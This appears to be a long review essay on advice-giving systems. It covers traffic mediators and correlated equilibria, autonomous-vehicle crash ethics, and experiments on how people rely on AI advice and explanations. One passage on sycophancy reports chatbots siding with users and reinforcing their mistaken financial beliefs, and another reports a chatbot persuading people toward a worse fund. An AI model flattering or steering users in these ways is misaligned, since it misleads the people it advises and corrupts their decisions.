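A user can in principle check a mediator for herself. *Learning When to Take Advice* (Hines and Larson, 2012) proposes a test. She first calculates whether obeying the mediator's published rule would be best for her if everyone else obeyed. If so, she obeys for a trial period and compares what people do with what the rule predicts. If the mismatch is large enough, it indicates that others are not obeying, and she stops. The trial in the paper's worked example lasts 2,100 rounds, which would take a commuter with two trips a day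 almost three years. The commuter would also have to know the app's rule and see what every other driver did.

### How people treat such advice

Meeting the obedience condition does not guarantee that advice is good for anyone. In *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad* (2010), Duffy and Feltovich had 192 people play chicken for money, with payoffs slightly different from Aumann's. Without a mediator, the equilibrium in which both players follow the same strategy pays 5.4 each. One set of recommendations met the obedience condition and would have paid 6.33 each if everyone had obeyed. People followed it 73% of the time, whereas their choices would have matched it 53% of the time by coincidence if they had ignored it. Another set also met the condition but would have paid only 4.8, and people followed it 54% of the time, little more than the 48% expected by coincidence.

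Another set of recommendations would have paid 6.8 if players had followed it, but it told them to yield so often that a player who expected the other to obey did better by disobeying. Players followed it 60% of the time overall and 51% in the last five rounds. They seem to have wanted advice that was both worth obeying and good for them. But even the recommendations players followed most often barely raised average earnings, from 5.39 in rounds without advice to 5.44, because both players obeyed in only about half of the pairings.

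Lu (2025) compared advice with a tax in *Persuade or Price?*. In groups of five, 170 people chose between a private option worth 30 or 10 points and a shared one worth 30 points minus five for each person who chose it. When the private option was worth 10, a group earned most if exactly two people chose the shared one, so the computer recommended the shared option to two people and the private option to the other three. About 75% of participants followed their recommendations across all rounds with advice, yet the average number choosing the shared option when the private one was worth 10 rose from 1.73 to 2.49. A five-point tax on the shared option lowered that average from 2.00 to 1.38.

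Lu attributes the rise to strategic gambling by people who ignored advice to stay away, hoping that others would follow it. But if everyone else complied, entering earned an average of 21.25 points, less than the 22.5 earned by staying away. Lu had not told participants the exact probabilities, so some may have misjudged them. Lu also concludes that the tax served the group better, but when the private option was worth 10, the advice brought the average number of people entering closer to the ideal of two than the tax did. Lu judges the tax against a target of one, which is the best number if nobody knows what the private option is worth.

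*An Experimental Study on Learning Correlated Equilibrium in Routing Games* (Zhu and Savla, 2022) reports an experiment in which 33 students each made 100 route choices. The students received advice that met the obedience condition, along with a rating based on earlier participants' reviews. They followed the advice more often when its rating was higher, but this is weak evidence about trust because the researchers had told them to follow it in proportion to the rating.

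### When obeying is not in the user's interest

If everyone knows how long both of Pigou's roads take, no recommendation can both produce the even split and meet the obedience condition. Aumann makes the same point about the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does. In his version, two selfish players get 1 each. If they tossed a coin to decide who would give way, they would average 3 each. But the player who lost the toss would get 0 by giving way and 1 by refusing, so she would refuse.

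People often overlook this problem when they design advice for others. Anufriev, Duffy and colleagues (2024), in *(Re-) Inventing the Traffic Light*, asked participants to write recommendations for robot players that would follow them only if doing so was in their own interest. In a game where players mainly needed to coordinate, 79% of participants found the best recommendations within five attempts. In the prisoner's dilemma, only 37% did, and many of the others kept recommending cooperation.

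An operator that still wants the better outcome for the group must compel users, pay them or hide something from them. Ramp meters, organ allocation and school timetables rely largely on compulsion, so people's compliance is not evidence that they benefit.

A toll can help the drivers on Pigou's roads, but only if the operator returns the money to them. If the toll on the narrow road is worth 30 minutes of a driver's time, half the drivers will use each road. Each driver's travel time and toll together are then worth 60 minutes, the same as without the toll. If the operator shares the revenue equally among all the drivers, and they value their time equally, the total falls to 45 minutes for each driver on either road.

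Concealment is riskier. The app with the blocked road withholds a fact, but drivers can know its rule and still have good reason to obey. If an app falsely showed 60 minutes for a clear narrow road, it could produce the same split only until drivers found out. After that, they would have reason to doubt its travel times even when it had correctly detected a broken-down lorry.

### Checking a claim of collective benefit

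An operator that says a diversion "helps everyone" makes several claims, which people can check separately. The first is about whose welfare counts. The 45-minute average covers drivers, but a diversion through a residential street also affects the people who live there.

The choice of measure also matters, because average travel time gives a minute the same weight for a commuter as for someone on the way to hospital. User ratings would be a poor substitute. Zhu and Savla's participants rated advice by how well it picked the fastest route. By that standard, half of Pigou's drivers would rate the app badly even though it had cut average travel time by a quarter.

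A claim of benefit also needs a counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the system or with a different choice. The diverted driver's 60-minute trip is 30 minutes worse than taking the narrow road today, no worse than the trip would be without the app, and 15 minutes worse than it would be under the toll with its revenue shared out. The app's records cannot show what would happen without it, because the narrow road never takes 60 minutes while the app is working. Someone would have to switch the app off on some days or study a similar town that doesn't use it.

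The operator should report how the gains and losses are distributed, since the average can improve while one neighbourhood loses every day. It should also say who chose the aim, because the traffic data don't determine it. In the example with the 70-minute road, an operator trying to shorten the longest trip would divert nobody, while one trying to shorten the average would divert five drivers in twelve. Designers may also have practical reasons that users would not guess. In interviews for *All things equal*, some experts on autonomous vehicles preferred a car that would hit one person rather than a group, partly because a single person's movements are easier to predict.

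### Whether benefit is enough without consent

Even if a system passes all these checks, people may disagree about whether its choice is justified. On a welfare view, the answer depends on how well people fare. Others hold that a benefit to the group does not justify making someone worse off if they have not agreed to it and cannot appeal.

The welfare view is more persuasive if it considers each person's prospects beforehand. *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* argues that a safety feature is in someone's interest if it improves her chances, even if she later has an accident. Similarly, advice to fly rather than take a more dangerous boat is good even if the plane crashes. A driver who is as likely as anyone to be sent down the 70-minute road can expect an average trip of about 50 minutes instead of 60, so the app is in her interest even on mornings when she loses ten minutes.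 This argument doesn't apply to people in a neighbourhood that the app always diverts.

One way to include them is the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, in which people choose the rules without knowing what position they will occupy. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* applies this to the choice of principles for AI. A driver who did not know where she lived might accept the app because of its average results, or reject it because of its effect on the people it always diverts. Either way, her choice is hypothetical, and some people will think she is entitled to be asked.

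The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich makes a related objection about self-driving cars. Himmelreich thinks that because people disagree about moral principles, designers need a compromise that society broadly accepts, rather than the answer to a moral puzzle. *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* agrees that broad acceptance is necessary, but doubts that a solution based on moral principles would lack it.

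The law may forbid killing one person even if it would save more people. *Coping with Moral Dilemmas in German Criminal Law Theory and Justice* describes a driver whose full school bus is about to hit an obstacle, which would kill everyone on board. If he avoids the obstacle by deliberately running over a pedestrian, German law does not regard this as justified, though it may excuse him.

A right of appeal fits the welfare view better than a right to refuse. A driver taking a sick child to hospital knows something the app doesn't, and the app would serve the group better if she could report it. An unlimited right to refuse would undo the benefit on Pigou's roads, because every diverted driver would gain by using it. An appeal therefore has to depend on something that distinguishes the user's case from the others, beyond the time lost to the diversion.

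### Cars that would sacrifice their passengers

The best-known surveys on this conflict concern self-driving cars in an unavoidable crash. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys of US residents. In the first, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of lives saved.

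Participants were less willing to buy a car that minimised deaths. When they imagined riding with a family member, their median likelihood of buying one was 19 on a scale up to 100, compared with 50 for a car that protected its passengers. In another survey, participants divided 100 points among different ways of programming a car. A car that would kill its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points when they judged how moral it was, 50 when they considered it for other people's cars, and 33 when they considered buying it.

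Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, and it has the same structure as Pigou's roads. Someone equally likely to be any of the eleven people in the crash would prefer the car to kill one rather than ten. But a buyer chooses only her own car, and that choice can protect her as a passenger but not as a pedestrian. She is safest if everyone else buys the self-sacrificing car and she buys one that protects its passengers.

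Later studies found people more willing to sacrifice themselves than the purchase figures suggest. In *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance*, Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues (2018) presented participants with dilemmas on the road and found them surprisingly willing to die to save others. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* reports that an earlier study by Frank and colleagues found people who took the passenger's perspective more willing to sacrifice the pedestrian than people who took the pedestrian's. Most of those who took the passenger's perspective still favoured sacrificing the passenger. These studies asked what the car should do, whereas the large gap in the original surveys appeared when people considered what to buy.

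The scenarios are also unrealistic about risk. Bonnefon and colleagues acknowledge that theirs left out any uncertainty about who would die. *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* argues that the risk of injury is critical to what people choose, but that experiments of this kind have mostly ignored it. A real car would have to weigh uncertain injuries to several people, so a survey about certain deaths is a poor guide to whether passengers would accept the car's decisions.

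Most participants disliked the idea of a law requiring every car to minimise deaths. The median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that, by delaying the adoption of cars that crash less often, the law could cause more deaths than it prevented. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* draws on the same surveys to argue for legislation, because buyers who could program their own cars would protect themselves and leave everyone worse off. To choose between these positions, a government would need to estimate how many deaths the law would prevent and how many the delay would cause. The purchase figures are a weak basis for the second estimate, since they record what people recruited online in 2015 said about a car they could not yet buy.

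## How people respond when a machine disagrees with them

Laboratory experiments record what people do when a machine's answer conflicts with their own, while surveys about self-driving cars record what people say they would accept. The experiments usually use questions to which the experimenter knows the right answer. In many of them, participants give their own answer, see the machine's, and then give a final answer. Researchers can then pick out the cases where the first two answers differed and see whether the participant switched.

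### The engine fire and the flawed forecaster

In 1992 the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues gave pilots a simulated engine fire in which an automated checklist wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning. As Jovchevski and colleagues recount, 75% of the pilots complied, although other cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake, so the automation accounts for about 50 of the 75 percentage points. Because the researchers made the automated checklist wrong on purpose, the result can't show how often pilots benefit from a correct one.

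A 2015 study of algorithm aversion by Dietvorst and colleagues found the opposite error, too little reliance on the algorithm, in people who had watched a forecasting program make mistakes. Four years later, Jennifer Logg and colleagues described "algorithm appreciation", a tendency to give more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from other people. Knowing how psychologists measure the use of advice helps explain why these seemingly contradictory results can all be true.

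### Weight of advice

The usual measure is the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the advice as a share of how far she could have moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a driver expects a trip to take 40 minutes and her app estimates 60. If she settles on 50, she has moved halfway to the app's figure, so the weight she gives it is 0.5. The weight would be 0 if she ignored the app and 1 if she adopted its figure. If she distrusted the app so much that she lowered her estimate to 35, the weight would be −0.25.

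*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) collects typical values for how far people move towards advice. The average is about 30% of the way. Logg and colleagues found about 45% for advice from algorithms, and another team found about 54% for general practitioners who used AI to assess cancer risk. These figures come from different tasks, so the adviser may not be the only reason they differ.

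You can't tell from any of them alone whether people used the advice too much or too little, because the best weight on the advice depends on how accurate each party is. If both make independent errors with no consistent bias, the weight that minimises the average squared error is the person's squared typical error divided by the sum of both squared errors. This is 0.5 when they are equally accurate, and 100 ÷ 125, or 0.8, when the driver is typically off by 10 minutes and the app by 5.

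With a weight of 0.45 on the app's estimate, this driver would typically be off by 5.9 minutes. That is much better than her own 10, but worse than the 5 she would get by copying the app or the 4.5 she would get with the best weight. She shows algorithm appreciation, since 0.45 is more than people usually give a human adviser. But she also gives too little weight to a forecaster that is more accurate than she is, which is the problem that worries researchers who study algorithm aversion.

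Experience accounts for more of the difference. The participants most averse to the program in Dietvorst and colleagues' study had seen it err, while people who never learn how advice turned out have no errors to hold against it. It also matters whether people have to act on the advice. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI and What Policymakers Should Know* describes a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many others. The meta-analysis found that people who had to decide whether to follow advice generally preferred human advice, while those who only evaluated it thought AI advice equally valid.

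### Pathologists with a fallible program

Of the 28 experts in Rosbach and colleagues' tumour-cell experiment, 25 were pathologists. Each judged 20 images unaided, then judged them again at least two weeks later with an AI program's estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The program was real, and it was very accurate on about half the images and often wrong on the rest. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) report in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, the first paper on the experiment, that the experts were unpaid and saw no clinical background for the images, which may have made them less careful than they are at work.

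Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the level of tumour cells that one kind of DNA test requires. By this measure, harmful switches to the AI's answer outnumbered helpful ones by 38 to 29. Yet the experts' average error fell from about 14 percentage points to about 12 when they had the program. Both can be true because only changes that cross 25% affect the first result. If the truth is 40%, an expert who moves from 60% to 45% cuts the error from 20 points to 5, but the estimate was already on the right side of 25%. A move from 27% to 23% is much smaller but counts as a reversal.

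The design makes it hard to know how much of this the AI caused. Everyone worked without it first, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Estimates of tumour cells also vary a good deal, and an expert who looked at the same image again after two weeks would sometimes give an estimate on the other side of 25% even without advice. A group that did both rounds without the AI would have shown how often this happens.

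A similar problem affects the study's main measure of reliance, which averaged 0.51. It is a version of the weight of advice that ignores the direction of each change. If the driver responded to her app's 60 minutes by lowering her estimate from 40 to 35, she would score 0.17, as if she had moved a sixth of the way towards the app. Ordinary variation between two estimates therefore counts as reliance. Rosbach and colleagues also ran a regression that accounts for direction, which gave the AI's figure a weight of 0.44 and the expert's own first estimate a weight of 0.55. Even 0.44 could be too high, since a second look may bring an expert closer to the truth, and so closer to a good program's answer, without any influence from the program.

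Time pressure did not make harmful switches more common. There were 19 with the countdown and 19 without it. In those cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it, though with so few cases the difference is uncertain.

More experienced pathologists relied on the program somewhat less, but experience does not reliably protect people from a machine's errors. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Mosier's group in which experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss problems the automation had not flagged. They also cite a 2023 study in which wrong AI recommendations made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms.

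### Physicians who could have learned that the AI was wrong

People who see the results of their decisions should be able to correct their trust in a machine. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 223 people who had described themselves as medical doctors on an online recruitment platform. Each doctor saw 60 imaginary patients with an imaginary disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. The doctor decided whether to give each patient the drug, then learned whether the patient had recovered. The classification was worthless because the drug worked no better in one group than in the other.

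In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The 105 doctors gave it to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100, where the right answer was 50 for both groups. Their average rating was too high for the "highly sensitive" patients, at 69.5, but close to correct for the others, at 51.

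The drug in the second experiment did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The 118 doctors still gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 68 for the first group and 47 for the second, when the correct rating for both was zero.

In the first experiment, the doctors' own choices helped to make the labels look accurate. At the average rates, a doctor would treat about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and see 19 of the 30 recover. She would treat only 17 of the others and see 14 recover. The first group would do better because she treated more of its patients with a drug that works. To see this, she would have to compare only the treated patients in each group. She would also have left just three "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how such patients do without the drug. Someone who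 always follows a system's advice likewise can't see what would have happened otherwise. The doctors' choices can't fully explain the results of the second experiment, where both groups recovered equally often whatever the doctors did.

No real patient was at risk. The doctors knew nothing about the disease beyond the labels and the outcomes, and they didn't know whether anyone had tested the AI. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that it may be reasonable to defer to a classification in that situation, as doctors do with clinical protocols, though they think the recovery rates should at least have changed the doctors' ratings. The mistakes may also have had little to do with AI, because members of the public made the same ones in the team's earlier experiments, which did not present the classification as the work of an AI.

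### Following good advice and resisting bad

Measuring appropriate reliance requires two numbers. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) uses the rate at which people switched when their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, and the rate at which they kept their first answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong.

These rates can help distinguish judgment from willingness to follow advice. Someone who switches in 70% of disagreements, regardless of who is right, will accept 70% of the good corrections and resist 30% of the bad ones. Her two rates add up to 100%, as they do for anyone who follows advice indiscriminately, however often. A sum above 100% means that a person can tell good advice from bad to some extent.

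Even real skill may not be enough to beat a good program. The doctor with the 90% program disagreed with it about 26 patients in 100, and the program was right about 18 of them. Suppose she accepts 12 of those 18 corrections and keeps her own answer in 6 of the 8 cases where she is right. Her rates are 67% and 75%, a sum of 142%. She is then right in 18 of the 26 disagreements, the same number as if she had always followed the program.

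Tsuchiya and Baba's participants showed much less skill than that. In the main part of the study, 260 people recruited online in Japan each made 50 yes-or-no predictions for a flat payment of $5.50. They predicted whether someone earned over $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed-dater would want to meet a partner again. On their own they were right 64% of the time, and each AI adviser was right 70% of the time. People with one adviser were not much better than chance at choosing when to follow its advice in any of the tasks. For them, the two rates added up to 108% in the income task, 109% in the reoffending task and 98% in the dating task, even though they followed advice on incomes much more readily than advice on defendants.

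When participants and their single adviser initially disagreed, the final answers were right 54%, 49% and 46% of the time. If their errors had been independent, participants who always followed the adviser would have been right about 57% of the time. This would have been only a small improvement, because the adviser was only slightly more accurate than the participants.

Some participants received advice from three or five AIs. Compared with one adviser, three raised accuracy from about 71% to 74% in the income task and from 64% to 68% in the dating task, but made no clear difference to predictions about defendants. Five AIs were no better than three. When the five AIs split three to two, people did no better after reading the advice than before.

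In the income task, unanimous advice made people far more compliant but only slightly more discerning. When all three advisers agreed, people accepted 90% of the good corrections but resisted only 21% of the bad ones. When one adviser dissented, they accepted 46% of the majority's good corrections and resisted 60% of its bad ones. The sum of the two rates, which measures discernment, was 111% with unanimous advisers and 106% with a dissenter.

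Whether they were wrong to give unanimity so much weight depends on whether the advisers' errors were independent. If three advisers are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their unanimous yes-or-no answers will be right about 93% of the time. But Tsuchiya and Baba drew all their advisers from one collection of models trained on the same 500 cases, and such models tend to make the same mistakes. A user who asks several chatbots for a second opinion faces this problem too, because she usually can't tell how much training the chatbots share.

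### Agreement, doubt and flattery

Disagreement with a machine can make people less confident even when they keep their own answer. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) reports an experiment by Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld with 440 people. After a short conversation with another player, each participant decided how much money to give that player and predicted how much the other had given in return. The researchers then showed them an estimate labelled as AI, which they had set above or below the participant's prediction. Participants' confidence fell, and it fell most among those who rejected the advice. No group made a second prediction without advice, so some of the fall may have come from having to think again.

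The study also found that, among people whose confidence was a good guide to their accuracy, 48% moved towards the advice when they felt unsure, compared with 14% when they felt confident. The difference was smaller among people whose confidence was a poor guide. The well-calibrated group responded sensibly, since they could tell when they were likely to be wrong and took more advice then. But the advice consisted of scripted estimates, so moving towards it could improve a prediction only by luck.

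In other experiments, confidence rose. Most groups of Tsuchiya and Baba's participants felt more confident after advice, and the pathologists' average confidence rose from 3.3 to 3.6 on a five-point scale when they had the program. The advisers in these experiments often agreed with the participants, while Soleimanof and Neufeld's never did.

People are often right to become more confident when a machine agrees with them. If a doctor is 80% sure of a diagnosis and a program that is 90% accurate reaches the same one independently, her odds rise from 4 to 1 to 36 to 1, which makes her 97% sure. The calculation fails if the program agrees because she has already told it what she thinks. If it would have endorsed either answer, its agreement is no evidence for hers, and she should stay 80% sure.

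Researchers call this tendency of chatbots to side with their users sycophancy. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI* describes research on people with mistaken beliefs about money. Ordinary chatbots corrected those beliefs about as well as a text box that asked people to reflect on why they held them. One explanation in the article is that the chatbots reinforced what users already thought. Systems that researchers had designed to correct the beliefs produced lasting corrections. A sycophantic assistant's disagreement is therefore more informative than its agreement, unless the user has signalled that she wants to be contradicted.

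A machine's agreement or disagreement can also affect trust in other people. In *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors*, Tutella (2026) reports an experiment in which 135 American adults had an online therapy session with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot playing a human doctor. An AI assistant then gave a second opinion on the recommended treatment. Participants found the recommendation more credible when the assistant agreed, and saw the medical question as more uncertain and the doctor as lazier when it disagreed. These effects appeared only among participants who found Dr. Alex human-like, and disagreement created the most uncertainty among people who already believed that machines are more accurate and objective than humans. The assistant's opinion did not depend on whether Dr. Alex was right, so these participants were judging the doctor on something unrelated to the quality of the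 advice.

People don't always want an adviser that agrees with them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the values of 121 people and showed them three AI advisers' replies to everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or spend more time with one's children. One adviser recommended the option that the participant's values favoured, for reasons that matched those values. Another recommended the same option for different reasons. The third appealed to the participant's values but recommended the opposite option. Participants chose to consult the third adviser most often, in 40% of selections, compared with about 33% expected by chance.

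This preference weakened when participants considered delegating a task to an adviser, and support shifted towards the adviser that shared both their reasons and their decision. Participants rejected every adviser in 12% of choices about consultation, but in 38% of choices about letting one act on their behalf. People may therefore welcome disagreement from a machine while they keep the final say, but be much less willing to accept it from one that acts for them. However, the tasks were hypothetical, and Park and colleagues inferred which option each person favoured from a values questionnaire, so some participants may have agreed with advice that was counted as opposing their view.

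### Whether people and AI do better together

If people were good at deciding when to follow a machine, the two together would do better than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, tested this with a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included only experiments that reported how well people, the AI, and the two together performed. To compare different tasks, they used Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in units of the standard deviation.

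Combinations of people and machines did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23. In the same way, the driver who moves 0.45 of the way towards a more accurate app's forecast ends up with an accuracy between her own and the app's.

The averages hide a large difference. When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was more accurate, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same design for several tasks:

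| | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

If people's errors were independent of the AI's, a person who always knew whose answer to choose would be right about 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds. The participants came close to that limit with the birds but fell far short of it with the reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one have little basis for choosing when the AI contradicts them.

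The type of task also mattered. When people had to choose from a fixed set of options, combinations of people and AI performed 0.27 worse than the better of the two alone. In open-ended tasks such as writing, the combinations performed 0.19 better, but there were few such results and the gain could be due to chance. Showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference, and neither did explanations.

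These results do not mean that a hospital should remove its doctors whenever a program outperforms them. The experiments varied widely and measured accuracy on tasks that researchers had chosen, and the person usually had no information that the AI lacked. In more than 95% of the combinations, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average result was positive, but too uncertain to rule out no effect.

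Participants also rarely had a chance to learn. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. A typical study had one session of about 30 decisions, with no practice and no outcome feedback, so participants never found out the right answers. Only 10 of the 74 papers included any condition with feedback.

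People and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone when there was feedback (by 0.12) and worse when there was none (by 0.17). Both estimates are compatible with no effect, and the estimated difference between them is 0.34, with a plausible range from just below zero to 0.69. The difference was larger among studies that also included explanations of the AI's answers. Berger and colleagues describe the evidence as tentative. None of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so those with feedback may have differed in other ways. However, in three studies with data on each decision, people did learn from informative signals to side with a more accurate AI.

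Feedback therefore seems likely to help, but its quality matters. The doctors in Vinas and colleagues' experiments learned the outcome after every one of their 60 decisions and still misjudged the AI. They saw only whether the patient recovered under the treatment they chose, and a patient could recover for reasons unrelated to the drug. By contrast, a person labelling birds learns the right answer whatever she chose. Drivers and clinicians mostly see only the outcome of the choice they made, and may see it late.

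### Why stated trust is a poor guide to reliance

Many people say in surveys that they distrust AI advice. In a Gallup survey reported in Fox Business' *Most Americans still trust financial advisors over AI tools*, 79% of Americans had confidence in financial advisers, and fewer than 30% trusted AI for financial guidance. This might suggest that a chatbot has little power to change people's financial decisions.

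In an online experiment reported in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every respect. The study had 3,700 participants, according to the University of Bayreuth's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026). An AI chatbot raised the share of people choosing the better fund by more than 20 percentage points when it promoted that fund, and lowered it by almost 30 points when it promoted the worse one. Human advisers with a financial incentive to persuade also moved people towards the fund they promoted, but significantly less.

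Some participants learned that the chatbot came from a bank with an interest in their choice. This information about the system's purpose should have made them cautious, but the chatbot influenced them as much as it did the others. The participants were not the people Gallup surveyed, and putting money in a virtual fund differs from investing a pension. Even so, low trust reported in surveys clearly doesn't guarantee that people will resist bad advice.

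Studies that measured both attitudes and behaviour in the same people have found only weak links between the two. In Vinas and colleagues' first experiment, doctors who considered the AI more reliable did not follow its labels significantly more than other doctors, nor did those who viewed AI in general more favourably. The study included 105 doctors, so it could have missed a modest effect. Tsuchiya and Baba compared how often people switched to the AI's answer with how much pressure they felt from it and how intelligent they thought it was. Only 3 of the 18 correlations were statistically significant, and about one would be expected to be significant by chance.

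People may follow a computer's wrong recommendation partly because checking it takes effort. Jovchevski and colleagues describe two findings by Skitka's group. When all the relevant information was easy to see, people's belief that computers make better decisions strongly predicted whether they would follow a wrong recommendation. When the information was harder to obtain, this belief mattered much less, and attention and effort mattered more. A person who does not think highly of a system may still follow it because she is busy and would have to click through three screens to find the evidence against it.

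A survey about AI in general also doesn't measure people's confidence in their own judgment. Rosbach and colleagues cite 1992 research by John Lee and Neville Moray, which found that reliance depends on the balance between people's trust in the automation and their confidence in themselves. For example, a driver who rates her trust in a navigation app at four out of ten will follow it in a foreign city, where she rates her own sense of direction at two, but ignore it on the way home, where she rates herself at nine.

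## Whether explanations help people tell a sound surprise from a mistake

Designers often add explanations to a system so that users can tell when to trust it. If an app sends a driver down a side street and reports that a lorry has broken down ahead, the driver may see why the detour is faster. But an explanation can also make a bad route sound sensible. Researchers compare how people treat right and wrong advice, with and without an explanation, to find out which effect is stronger.

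### What a good explanation would change

An explanation helps people judge surprising advice if it leads them to accept more correct advice and less wrong advice. If they accept more of both, the explanation has persuaded them without improving their judgment. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the same standard to tests of how well people work with AI.

A rise in accuracy doesn't prove that people are judging better. The doctor and the 90% program disagree about 26 patients in 100, and the program is right in 18 of those cases. If she follows it in a random half of the disagreements, she will be right in 13 on average. If a persuasive explanation led her to follow it in three-quarters of them, regardless of who was right, she would be right in 15.5 on average. If an explanation led her to accept three-quarters of the good advice and only a quarter of the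 bad, she would be right in 19.5, more than the 18 she would get by always following the program.

The persuasive explanation improves her results only because the program is usually right when they disagree. If the program were right in only 8 of the 26 disagreements, the same explanation would lower her average from 13 to 10.5.

### What a system can show its user

Some explanations show which inputs mattered most, for example by highlighting the words that led a program to classify a review as positive. Others give reasoning in sentences. A system can also show a confidence estimate, or evidence that the user can check, such as a picture from a traffic camera.

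These explanations help with different problems. The driver who knows about the Thursday market could learn from a list of the app's inputs whether it accounts for road closures, but not whether its route is fastest on an ordinary day.

A confidence figure can show a user which disagreements to concede if it is calibrated, meaning that the program is right about 85% of the time when it gives a figure of 85%. Suppose the 90% program gives 98% confidence for three-quarters of the patients and 66% for the rest, and the doctor is right about 80% of the patients in both groups. If she follows the program when its confidence is 98% and keeps her own answer otherwise, she will be right about 93.5% of patients, compared with 90% if she always follows it. However, Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis found no significant benefit from displaying confidence, so people may not use the figures this way.

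### Persuading and checking

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence that explanations persuade people. In the study, 1,626 people recruited online judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Some saw the answer and confidence of an AI that was about as accurate as they were, while others also saw highlighted phrases or a short argument for the answer.

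On the beer reviews, the AI was right 84% of the time and people working alone were right 82% of the time. People who saw its answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation of its answer were right 88% of the time. Explanations did not significantly change overall accuracy in any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and logic questions, people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

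Bansal and colleagues also tried showing evidence for the AI's second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. If a review opened with praise and ended with criticism, for example, the display highlighted a passage supporting each answer. People then followed the AI less often when it was unsure, but their final answers were no more accurate. Bansal and colleagues point out that a person who rightly doubts the AI must still find the correct answer.

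*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) found that explanations help when they make an answer much easier to check. In five experiments with 731 people, a simulated AI suggested which exit a maze led to. For some participants it also highlighted a path, which ran through a wall whenever the suggested exit was wrong. In mazes 10 or 25 squares across, the path made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In mazes 50 squares across, where finding the way alone took much more effort, people with the path accepted fewer wrong exits.

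Written directions such as "left, left, up" did not have this benefit, presumably because tracing them through the maze was tedious. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a right one earned them more money. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that over-reliance is partly a choice about how much effort to put into checking. Their mazes were a favourable case, though, because every wrong answer came with a visible flaw, whereas a doctor may find nothing wrong with the argument for a wrong diagnosis.

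Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) generalized this idea into a theory that explanations improve decisions only as far as they let people verify the answer. For example, a sentence from a trusted encyclopedia lets people verify that Einstein was born in Ulm. A highlighted sentence of praise is not enough to verify that a whole review is positive, and no explanation can let a judge verify in advance whether a defendant will reoffend.

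Fok and Weld listed 29 earlier results. In eight of them, people who had the AI's explanations did better than either people or the AI alone, but in three of those eight, people who had the AI without explanations did too. The other five were the only ones in which Fok and Weld judged that the explanation let people verify the answer. The pattern is striking, but they sorted the explanations when they already knew the results.

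Fok and Weld's theory also suggests what a navigation app should show. They imagine a maze with three exits, in which the AI must pick the nearest. They expect that showing only the path to the recommended exit would not help, because it doesn't show that the other two are farther away. People would need to see the shortest path to each exit. Similarly, a driver learns little from a highlighted side street on the map. She needs the app's estimated times for both the side street and the main road, and some reason to believe them.

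### Visual puzzles and logic questions

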